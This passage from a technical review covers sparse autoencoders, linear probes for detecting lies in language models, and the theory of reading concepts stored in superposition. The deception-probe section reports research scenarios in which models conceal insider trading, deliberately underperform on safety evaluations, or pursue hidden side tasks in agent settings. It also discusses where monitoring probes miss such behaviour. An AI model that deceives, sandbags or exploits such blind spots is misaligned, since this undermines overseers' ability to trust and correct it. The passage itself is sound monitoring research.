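Such latents depend on the random start of training. In the five most affected models, an average of 43 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second SAE trained on the same data, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. An older penalty on the total size of the latents discourages the pair in the example, because the pair's values add up to 20 and the single latent's value is 16. Adding this penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top latents that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9%. Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. With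 this remedy, 73% to 99.5% of the top latents reappeared in the affected models.

Subtracting the dominant direction hardly affected probing. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to identify the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topics of news stories and the emotions in short texts, averaging activations over up to 64 tokens. With 20 latents, the subtraction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. The table gives average accuracies in percent for the standard SAEs in four of the models.

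| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

Massive activations therefore cast doubt on claims about how completely an SAE captures a model's activations and which latents matter most, but they do not explain why probes on raw activations outperform probes on SAE latents. The gap shrinks as the SAE probe receives more latents, which again suggests that information about a label is spread over many of them.

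Whitening the activations before training an SAE may help more. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening improved probes on a few latents even though it made reconstruction worse. In Delisle and Tan's own test on Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening cut the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4% but multiplied the total error by 2.4. Whitening is invertible, so it adds no information, and a linear probe on the full activation doesn't need it. An SAE can still benefit because whitening changes how much each direction contributes to the squared error, which affects which directions the SAE learns to preserve.

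## Models instructed to lie, read with probes and with learned features

Honesty is harder to label than truth because the label depends on what a model represents as true as well as on what it outputs. Many researchers get labels with little effort by instructing a model to be dishonest and treating its activations under that instruction as examples of dishonesty. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe this way in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, and the probe detected lies in settings quite unlike its training data. Later tests suggest that the probe also responds to many things other than lying.

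### One reply under two instructions

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a probe using instructions to be honest or deceptive. Each training example begins with an instruction such as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers write the model's reply themselves, using the same simple fact under both instructions, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. They drop the last five tokens of the reply so that it breaks off after words like "The blue whale is the", where a true or a false ending is still possible. They then fit a logistic regression that predicts the instruction from the activations at the remaining tokens.

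To score a new reply of $T$ tokens, they average the probe's output over the tokens:

$$\bar s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w\cdot h_t + b) = w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big) + b$$

Averaging a linear probe's scores over the tokens in a reply gives the same result as scoring the average activation. This reduces noise but can hide a short lie in a long reply. For example, if higher scores indicate lying, and 10 tokens score 3 while the other 90 score −1, the average is −0.6, and a cutoff at zero would class the reply as honest.

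The model wrote the test replies itself. In one scenario it conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. Even so, if one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a cutoff that flags 1% of honest replies produces about 100 false alarms for every deceptive reply. Researchers who study monitoring therefore also report recall, the share of deceptive replies caught, at a fixed false-alarm rate.

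### What the contrast holds constant and what it confounds

Since the reply is identical under both instructions, its wording, topic, length and truth can't predict the label. That rules out the plausibility problem that affects probes trained on true and false sentences. But the label coincides exactly with the instruction, so the probe can use anything the instruction changes in the activations. This could be an intention to deceive, the mention of deception in the prompt, or the model's playing a character.

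The probe may also be detecting whether the model obeys its instruction. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the training facts are all true, so stating one follows the honest instruction and violates the dishonest one. The labels "obeys the instruction" and "honest" are therefore identical on the training data. Cutting off the last five tokens weakens this confound, though some facts may be clear before the cut.

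Natarajan and colleagues found that probe performance depends mostly on the wording of the instructions. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and no other factor accounted for more than 2.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

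With the original instructions, the Gemma probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 on ten sets of the model's own replies. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on known facts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. The smaller model may explain part of the drop from the original results. Probes trained on each test set's own data scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain the relevant information.

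Instructions about lying under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697. However, the researchers picked those instructions after seeing the test results, which inflates the score. The single probe that did best on a small validation set raised the mean across the ten sets only to 0.721. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception comes in several kinds that need different probes. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that probes transfer poorly to sycophantic lying. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that each probe mostly learns the associations of the words in its instructions.

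### Separating lies from prompts

Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the probe for Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on replies by characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the table's first column, the true replies follow an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones follow the character's prompt, so a probe can succeed by telling the prompts apart. In the next column, both the true and the false replies follow the character's prompt. The last column comes from a separate test in which the correct answer breaks an instruction. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". All scores are AUROCs.

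| What the probe's training data contrast | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

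The drop from 0.862 to 0.438 suggests that the instruction-trained probe mainly detected the character's prompt. Scores barely changed for the two probes whose training data never paired honesty with a particular prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's assertion that the Earth is flat as a lie because it contradicts what the model answers by default. Such a character arguably isn't trying to deceive anyone, so a probe for deceptive intent might reasonably not flag these replies. But a probe that didn't flag them should have scored near chance in the first column too.

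The probe fails the obedience test badly, as the confound predicts, but this failure is harder to attribute to the contrast between instructions because the two probes trained without that contrast also fail badly. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that chat models represent falsehood and disobedience similarly, since post-training teaches them to be honest. Their own probe, in the last row, passes because its training data include questions where obeying means answering falsely. Its score of 0.976 on the same-prompt test is more impressive, since the training data contain no characters like those in that test.

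### Predicting the instructed answer

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses probes and sparse autoencoders to study instructed lies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct were given factual statements to label "True" or "False" under one of three prompts. One prompt describes an honest assistant and asks for a correct assessment, another describes a dishonest assistant and asks for an incorrect one, and a neutral prompt does neither.

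The models often failed to lie as instructed. Under the dishonest prompt, Llama still answered correctly on 10.3% of simple affirmative statements and 32.4% of negated ones. Under the honest prompt, it answered correctly on 97.1% and 92.9%, respectively.

Long and colleagues trained probes on the activation at the last token before the answer. They labeled each example with the answer the prompt called for, so a true statement under the dishonest prompt was labeled "False". At layer 16 of Llama, logistic probes were 77.2% accurate under the honest prompt, 74.9% under the neutral one and 71.3% under the dishonest one. TTPD, which Bürger and colleagues designed to handle negation, was 82.6%, 85.6% and 79.2% accurate under the same three prompts.

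They infer from this that a single boundary predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts, and that the factual information therefore remains while later layers change the output. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt. Under the dishonest prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for it is a truth probe with the signs of its weights reversed. The accuracies would look the same whether the activations represented the truth, the planned answer or both.

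Training a probe under one prompt and testing it under another can tell these apart. Jayabahu did this with a simple game, in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label. In conversations with rivals they are opposites, so for any probe trained only on allies,

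$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

when tested on rivals. At the final layer of a Gemma and a Qwen model under instructions to deceive rivals, ally-trained probes scored 0.015 and 0.019 for truth. They were therefore almost perfect at reading the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000, though they also had about twice as many examples.

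In earlier layers of both models, probes trained on conversations with allies read the true bit perfectly even in conversations with rivals. This supports Long and colleagues' view that the models represent the truth in the middle layers and change the answer later. However, the game is an easy case because the prompt states the bit, and the probe may be reading a stored copy of it.

### Latents that switch with the instruction

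Long and colleagues also passed the same activations through existing SAEs and averaged each latent's activity under each prompt. In Llama, the averages under the honest and dishonest prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. The averages under the honest and neutral prompts stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

Long and colleagues then looked at the two latents per layer whose average activation changed most. For example, one at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and one at layer 32 responded strongly to the dishonest prompt and hardly at all to the honest one. They describe such latents as a compact "honesty subspace" that could be a basis for detecting deception.

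The paper presents the SAE as succeeding where a simpler method failed, but the two were tested on different tasks. On varied claims from outside the templates, a plot of the top two principal components did not separate true statements from false ones, while the SAE latents still changed clearly between prompts. The latents could change without tracking truth, because the prompts differ in several words and the activation at the last token can depend on all of them.

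### Whether the "honesty subspace" adds anything

The probes and the latents can't be compared directly, because the probes predict "True" or "False" and the latents distinguish the instructions. A fair comparison would need an ordinary linear probe trained on the raw activations to tell the honest prompt from the dishonest one. Long and colleagues did not report such a probe or a detection score for the latents. They chose the latents whose averages changed most between the two prompts. A mean-difference probe weights its inputs by the same kind of change, so a probe on the raw activations could well match the latents.

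Knowing the instruction is also not enough to detect a lie. Let $t$ be the truth value of a statement and $a$ the model's answer, each 1 for true and −1 for false.

| $t$ | $a$ | Lie? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No |
| −1 | −1 | No |
| 1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | Yes |

If the truth $t$ and the answer $a$ are plotted as the corners of a square, the lies fall at opposite corners, so no weighted sum of $t$ and $a$ separates them from the honest answers. A linear probe with access only to these two quantities would fail. An SAE's encoder could supply the nonlinear step, so a latent that was active exactly when the answer contradicted the truth would be valuable.

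The statements that Llama answered correctly despite the dishonest prompt could help identify a latent that tracks lying rather than the instruction to lie. On these statements, a latent that tracks the instruction should stay active, while one that tracks lying should be inactive. Long and colleagues did not make this comparison. They also did not suppress the latents to see whether the model stopped lying, so the claim that these latents modulate the answer is a conjecture.

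Their results therefore give no evidence that the honesty subspace improves on a probe. The subspace may offer a list of candidate features to inspect, but that list is less certain for Llama, because Long and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base model to the instruction-tuned one.

### Training on a handful of lies

Instructed lies are plentiful, but a company monitoring a deployed model might find only a few real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how well probes work with 1 to 10 dishonest examples. They used MASK, which establishes a model's belief with neutral questions before applying pressure. For example, the model might be asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, then asked again after being told that the user's boss insists on 1905. They kept only questions that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had answered correctly without pressure, and probed layer 50 during its final reply.

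The comparison covered four families of probe: linear probes, attention-pooled probes, probes on the 1,024 top-ranked SAE latents, and centroid probes. A centroid probe takes the cosine between the reply's activation $x$ and the average dishonest activation, then subtracts the cosine between $x$ and the average honest activation. It fits no weights.

There were 13 probes in total. Every type except the attention probe came in four versions, which used the mean across tokens, the maximum, the last token or a softmax weighting.

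Tyagi and Heimersheim trained each probe once with equal numbers of honest and dishonest examples, and once with 340 honest ones. For the five probes with the highest AUROC, the extra honest examples raised AUROC by an average of 0.055 and recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.034. With 50 to 150 dishonest examples, the AUROC gain shrank to 0.007. These averages do not show how the four families rank.

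The error in a mean difference helps explain the pattern. If activations within each class have variance $\sigma^2$ along some direction, the estimated difference between the class averages has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of dishonest and honest examples. With five of each, this is $0.4\sigma^2$. Raising the honest examples to 340 cuts it to about $0.2\sigma^2$, and no further amount of honest data could bring it below that. With 100 dishonest examples, the same change only takes it from $0.02\sigma^2$ to $0.013\sigma^2$, so there is little error left to remove.

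On a parallel task, detecting spam emails with Gemma-2-9B, extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 and recall by 0.093. The benefit mostly disappeared when the probes were tested on text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 and recall fell by 0.031. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam. Doubling the positives with synthetic spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but adding more eventually reduced performance. The centroid probes declined most, perhaps because repetitive examples pull the class average to one side. The SAE probes were an exception and kept improving even at 10 or 20 times the original number. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not try synthetic examples on MASK, where they would be most needed for monitoring.

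### Larger probes trained on falsehoods

With far more data, probe design can matter a great deal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four designs on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the text. All four probes read activations from six layers. The linear and multilayer probes use only the last token and average their scores across layers. The covariance probe uses every token in the final exchange and measures how the activations vary together, and the axial probe is a small transformer that attends across tokens and layers.

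On held-out transcripts of the same kind, the probes on Qwen3.5-397B's activations had AUROCs of 0.925 (linear), 0.956 (multilayer), 0.997 (covariance) and 0.998 (axial). SHADE-Arena, in which agents pursue a hidden side task that the user did not request, was the harder test. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything unrequested, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On this test, the four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of each other on most of the larger models, with Kimi K3 the exception. The table shows Kimi K3's results alongside Nemotron-3 Ultra's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

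| Probe | Parameters, Kimi K3 | AUROC, Kimi K3 | Recall, Kimi K3 | Recall, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 43,014 | 0.89 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Multilayer | 11.0 million | 0.94 | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Axial | 8.1 million | 0.98 | 61.2% | 29.9% |
| Covariance | 5.5 million | 0.98 | 64.5% | 29.1% |

On Kimi K3, the linear probe has an AUROC of 0.89 but catches only about one in six hidden-task steps, while the designs that read many tokens catch nearly four times as many. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe catches the most. A near-perfect score on the training distribution is therefore a poor guide to which design will work best on agents.

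The covariance probe has half as many parameters as the multilayer probe but does better on Kimi K3, which suggests that reading more tokens helps more than adding capacity. Tuning may account for some of this gap, because Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B. Better settings for Kimi K3 would have raised the multilayer probe's AUROC on held-out transcripts from 0.917 to 0.946.

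The gap between the probe designs also depended on the type of lie. When a hint led models to abandon an answer they had given consistently without it, the axial and covariance probes beat the linear and multilayer ones. When models developed in China gave false answers about politically sensitive topics, all four designs scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

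## When linearly encoded concepts cannot be read linearly

A model can store a concept along a direction even when no weighted sum of its activations reads the concept correctly. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that superposition causes this, because it packs more concepts into an activation than there are dimensions. They study sparse coding as an alternative, which searches each activation separately for the few concepts behind it. They also use it to investigate why SAEs do badly on unfamiliar data, as they did in Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison.

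### Linear storage and linear recovery

Researchers often treat storage and recovery as one claim. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate them. Linear storage is the familiar sum of directions, $h = \sum_j z_j a_j$, where concept $j$ has strength $z_j$ and direction $a_j$. Linear recovery is a claim about the readout. It requires a probe $b_i$ for each concept $i$ such that $b_i \cdot h$ stays within a fixed tolerance of $z_i$ on every input in some stated set. Substituting the sum into the probe's score gives

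$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference from other active concepts. With more concepts than dimensions, no set of probes can remove all the interference.

The probe's direction $b_i$ can differ from the storage direction $a_i$, because it only has to be nearly at right angles to the storage directions of the other concepts. Garg and colleagues construct cases where $b_i$ is almost at right angles to $a_i$ itself. This is an extreme version of the gap between the best classifier and the mean difference.

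### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose three concepts lie along the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, and each is either off or on at strength 1. A probe for the first concept fires when the first coordinate exceeds 0.85.

| Active concepts | Activation | First concept on? | Probe fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | No | No |
| First | (1, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Second | (0.71, 0.71) | No | No |
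| Third | (0.71, −0.71) | No | No |
| First and second | (1.71, 0.71) | Yes | Yes |
| First and third | (1.71, −0.71) | Yes | Yes |
| Second and third | (1.41, 0) | No | Yes |
| All three | (2.41, 0) | Yes | Yes |

The probe is right when each concept occurs alone but fails when the second and third occur together. No other linear threshold would be right on every row either. The point $(1, 0)$ lies on the line between $(0, 0)$ and $(1.41, 0)$, so any weighted sum gives it a score between theirs, and if both of those scores are below the cutoff, so is the score of $(1, 0)$. A nonlinear rule could still read the concept, because all eight activations are different.

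The probe would score 100% on a test set where the second and third concepts never occur together. Lee and colleagues propose defining linear representation relative to a dataset. Under their definition, the first concept would be linearly represented on that test set but not on one where the second and third concepts occur together.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyze a related case in which concepts have graded strengths and a linear probe must tell whether the first concept's strength exceeds one half. In training, the first concept occurs with the second, and the second with the third. In the test, the first occurs with the third. A line parallel to the second concept's direction separates the training data perfectly, but separating the test data requires a line parallel to the third concept's direction. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, the paper's formula gives the probe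 75% accuracy on the test data. The probe misses half of the cases where the first concept is above the threshold and makes no other errors.

### How many dimensions recovery takes

Let $m$ be the number of concepts and $k$ the largest number active at once. Ignoring constant factors, the two bounds are

$$d_{\text{sparse}} \approx k \ln\frac{m}{k}, \qquad d_{\text{linear}} \approx \frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{m}{k}$$

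With a million concepts and 100 active, the first formula gives about 920 dimensions and the second about 20,000. The first comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and gives the number of dimensions that are enough for nonlinear recovery. Garg and colleagues proved the second, which gives the number that linear recovery needs. They also show that $k^2 \ln m$ dimensions are enough for linear recovery, again up to a constant.

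Both bounds apply when recovery must work for every combination of up to 100 concepts, with no noise and well-chosen directions. The sparse method must also be given those directions. The linear bound assumes a fixed permitted error, though Garg and colleagues also prove a version for concepts that are either on or off and are read using a cutoff.

The figures of 920 and 20,000 assume the hidden constants are 1, so they illustrate how fast the requirements grow and are not estimates for a real model. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, sparse recovery began to work when the constant was about 2, which would double the 920. The 20,000 is less well supported, because Garg and colleagues' proof works with groups of $m/(4k+1)$ concepts, about 2,500 here, and by itself cannot show that linear recovery needs more than about 2,500 dimensions.

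The $k^2$ in the linear bound comes from the worst case. Randomly chosen directions in $d$ dimensions typically have dot products of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude. If all $k$ active concepts shift a probe's score the same way, the interference is about $k/\sqrt{d}$, and keeping it small takes on the order of $k^2$ dimensions. If each concept raises or lowers the score at random, most of the interference cancels, leaving about $\sqrt{k/d}$, and keeping that small takes only on the order of $k$ dimensions.

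Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a bound for this milder case. If the directions are random and the set of active concepts is fixed in advance, linear recovery succeeds with high probability in on the order of $k \ln m$ dimensions. With constants included, the bound is about 15,300 dimensions for a million concepts ($m$), 100 of them active ($k$), with an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. That is enough to recover all million concepts at once, but fewer dimensions might also be enough.

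A truth probe has to read only one concept. With 100 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference is $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$. A cutoff halfway between off and on is 3.2 standard deviations away, so if the interference is roughly Gaussian, the probe misclassifies about 0.07% of inputs. Superposition alone would therefore cause few errors for a well-placed probe on typical inputs. Errors could be more common on test data where the concepts that interfere with truth occur together more often than by chance.

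### Sparse coding for each input

Sparse coding starts from a dictionary $D$, a matrix whose columns are the concepts' directions. For each activation $h$, it finds the code $z$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac12 \lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

This resembles the SAE's training loss, but here the dictionary is fixed and the search runs again for every new input. One iteration is

$$z \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(z + \eta\, D^\top (h - Dz)\big)$$

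Here $h - Dz$ is the part of the activation that the current code $z$ does not reconstruct. Multiplying it by $D^\top$ measures how well each concept matches this remainder, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The function $S_{\eta\lambda}$ moves every entry towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, stopping at zero. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use a faster version called FISTA, which adds momentum.

Take the three directions above, with the first and second concepts on, so $h = (1.71, 0.71)$. Let $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and start from $z = (0, 0, 0)$. The dot products of $h$ with the three directions are 1.71, 1.71 and 0.71. Halving these and subtracting 0.05 gives $z = (0.80, 0.80, 0.30)$. The third concept gets 0.30 although it is off, because its direction overlaps with the first. The next iteration uses the part of $h$ that $z$ does not yet reconstruct, and gives $(0.81, 0.92, 0.17)$. By the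 ninth iteration, the third entry is exactly zero, and $z$ eventually converges to $(0.94, 0.94, 0)$.

An SAE replaces the search with one pass through its encoder. An encoder with weights $0.5\,D^\top$ and a constant of −0.05 for each latent would output the first iteration, $(0.80, 0.80, 0.30)$. Training can find better weights, but the encoder still has no second step in which one latent's activity can lower another's. Each ReLU latent is also active only when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so no latent could be active on exactly the rows of the table where the first concept is on. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O’Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) proves more generally that this kind of encoder cannot infer sparse codes accurately, even when the codes can be recovered.

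Per-input coding can fail too. Turning on the second and third concepts produces the activation $(1.41, 0)$ with a total activity of 2, but the first concept at strength 1.41 fits it equally well with a total of 1.41. Minimizing total activity therefore gives the wrong answer. Capping every strength at 1 would not fix this, since strengths of $(1, 0.29, 0.29)$ also fit and total about 1.59. The method gets this case right only if each strength is restricted to 0 or 1. Such ambiguities disappear when there are enough dimensions for the number of active concepts.

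### Encoder errors and dictionary errors

An SAE might produce bad codes because its encoder searches for them badly or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. To tell these causes apart, Barin-Pacela and colleagues created artificial data with between 50 and 10,000 known concepts, compressed into fewer dimensions. Active concepts had random strengths between 0 and 1, and the label was whether the first concept's strength exceeded 0.5. The first concept occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in the test.

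The table shows results with 10 active concepts and 5,000 training examples. The recovery score is the average correlation between each entry of the code and the true concept matched to it, so 1 is perfect. "Classical learning" alternates between computing codes for the data and updating the dictionary.

| Source of the dictionary | How the code is computed | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | SAE encoder | About 0.15–0.4 |
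| SAE | Per-input coding | About 0.15–0.4 |
| Classical learning | Per-input coding | About 0.75–0.95 |
| True directions | Per-input coding | At least 0.95 |

With the true dictionary, recovery stayed near perfect at every size, and a classifier trained on the codes was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. Superposition had therefore not destroyed the information. Replacing the SAE's encoder while keeping its dictionary hardly helped, which suggests that the problem was the dictionary, whose columns had the right lengths but the wrong directions.

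The TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents, was the exception. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and its codes had a recovery score of about 0.87. With 5,000 concepts, only 3% of the latents it activated were correct.

These tests do not rule out the encoder as a cause of the failures, because a wrong dictionary would hide the benefit of a better search. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failures to the encoder in the abstract of the version published in conference proceedings in August 2026, and report that per-input coding helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. The figures above come from their October revision, where tuning $\lambda$ still raised the score with some SAE dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4, so the search made some difference. But a larger encoder did not help in a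 three-concept example. It reconstructed the training combinations almost perfectly, but mapped the new combination onto patterns from training.

With up to 500 concepts, classical dictionary learning was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 10,000 concepts, its recovery score fell to about 0.3, and the probe overtook it. The probe's score for recovering all the concepts was only 0.07 at large sizes, but its AUROC for the labelled concept stayed at about 0.93. Labels for one concept seem to compensate for a lot of interference. The case for replacing truth probes with sparse coding therefore depends on learning good dictionaries at a scale where current methods fail.

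### Tests on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared SAEs with classical dictionary learning on activations from two language models. They used 2,048 latents for Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions, and 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Following the SAEBench benchmark, they trained classifiers on the codes. For Pythia, they used eight text datasets, none of them about truth.

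The researchers see the results as further evidence that the dictionary is at fault. But nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so they could not repeat the comparison that made the artificial experiments informative. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, about 24 per latent, compared with at least 61,000 activations per latent for Bricken and colleagues' SAEs. A dictionary trained on so little text may be poor for reasons that more data would fix.

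Encoders with several steps gave mixed results in a larger model. Vompa replaced activations in Qwen3-4B with SAE reconstructions and measured the increase in the model's prediction loss. A one-pass TopK SAE raised the loss by 0.100. An encoder that picks one latent at a time, and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, raised it by 0.041. Another encoder, which revises all its latents together, raised it by 0.098 with four steps and 0.132 with sixteen. Each encoder was trained with its own dictionary, so any improvement over the TopK SAE could come from better codes, better directions or both. Vompa did not test whether any of the encoders improved classification.

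### Bindings that a probe reads and an SAE misses

The information in the artificial data was hard for a linear probe to read, but *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (ICML 2026) presents a case where linear probes worked perfectly and SAEs did not. The case concerns binding, which is how a model keeps track of who goes with what. After "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London", for example, a model needs to represent which person lives in which city, as well as the names and cities themselves. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, had warned that searches for meaningful features might miss this kind of information, which they called "dark matter".

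The study's two-layer transformer solved a synthetic retrieval task perfectly. *Investigating Relational Composition*, apparently a write-up of the same project, describes the setup. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, each made of an entity, a relation and a value, and ends with a query for the value that goes with one entity and relation. The first layer writes an "address" for each fact, identifying its entity and relation, and stores the value separately. The second layer finds the address that matches the query and retrieves the value.

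The address is almost exactly a sum:

$$\text{address}(e, r) \approx \mu + u_e + v_r$$

with one vector for the entity, one for the relation and a shared mean. This formula explains 99.8% of the variance across 1,000 addresses. Linear probes identified the full address with 100% accuracy. Moving an address to another fact, and corrupting the original, made the model retrieve the other fact's value, so the model uses what the probes read.

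The researchers then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, eight of them active at a time. For each address or value, they found the latent that identified it best and computed that latent's F1 score. In the residual stream, the average score was 0.958 for values but 0.195 for full addresses. The model still solved the task perfectly using the SAE's reconstructions, so the SAE had kept the information without having a reliable latent for each address.

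The test explains part of this failure. With 1,000 addresses and about 100 values, 1,024 latents were too few to give each its own. Training an SAE also wouldn't favor a latent for each address if the model builds addresses from separate parts, because one latent per entity and one per relation would cover them all with fewer latents. But the latents didn't match the parts cleanly either, which is stronger evidence of failure. At the output of the attention head that writes the addresses, the average F1 was 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations. Even these scores may understate what the latents contain. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes SAE latents in another small model whose values, not just their on/off status, encode the order of two inputs.

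### Whether truth is stored this way

Neither study tested truth, answer correctness or honesty. In the artificial data, the label is the strength of one concept. The binding task contains no false statements, and the model only retrieves facts from the prompt. To judge "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", a model must compare a binding in the text with knowledge from training.

Interference is only one possible explanation for the failures of truth probes on negation, counting and arithmetic. If it made truth hard for linear probes to read, small nonlinear networks might be expected to do better, but they have generally not beaten the best linear truth probes. However, a small network trained on limited labels is a weak substitute for sparse coding.

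To test this directly, researchers could train a linear probe on statements that combine truth value with negation, topic and language in only some of the possible ways, then test it on the missing combinations. If the probe failed on these, they could fit a second one on all the combinations. If the second probe succeeded, that would mean the first had learned a shortcut. If it also failed while per-input coding succeeded, that would be evidence that the model stores truth in a form no linear probe can read.
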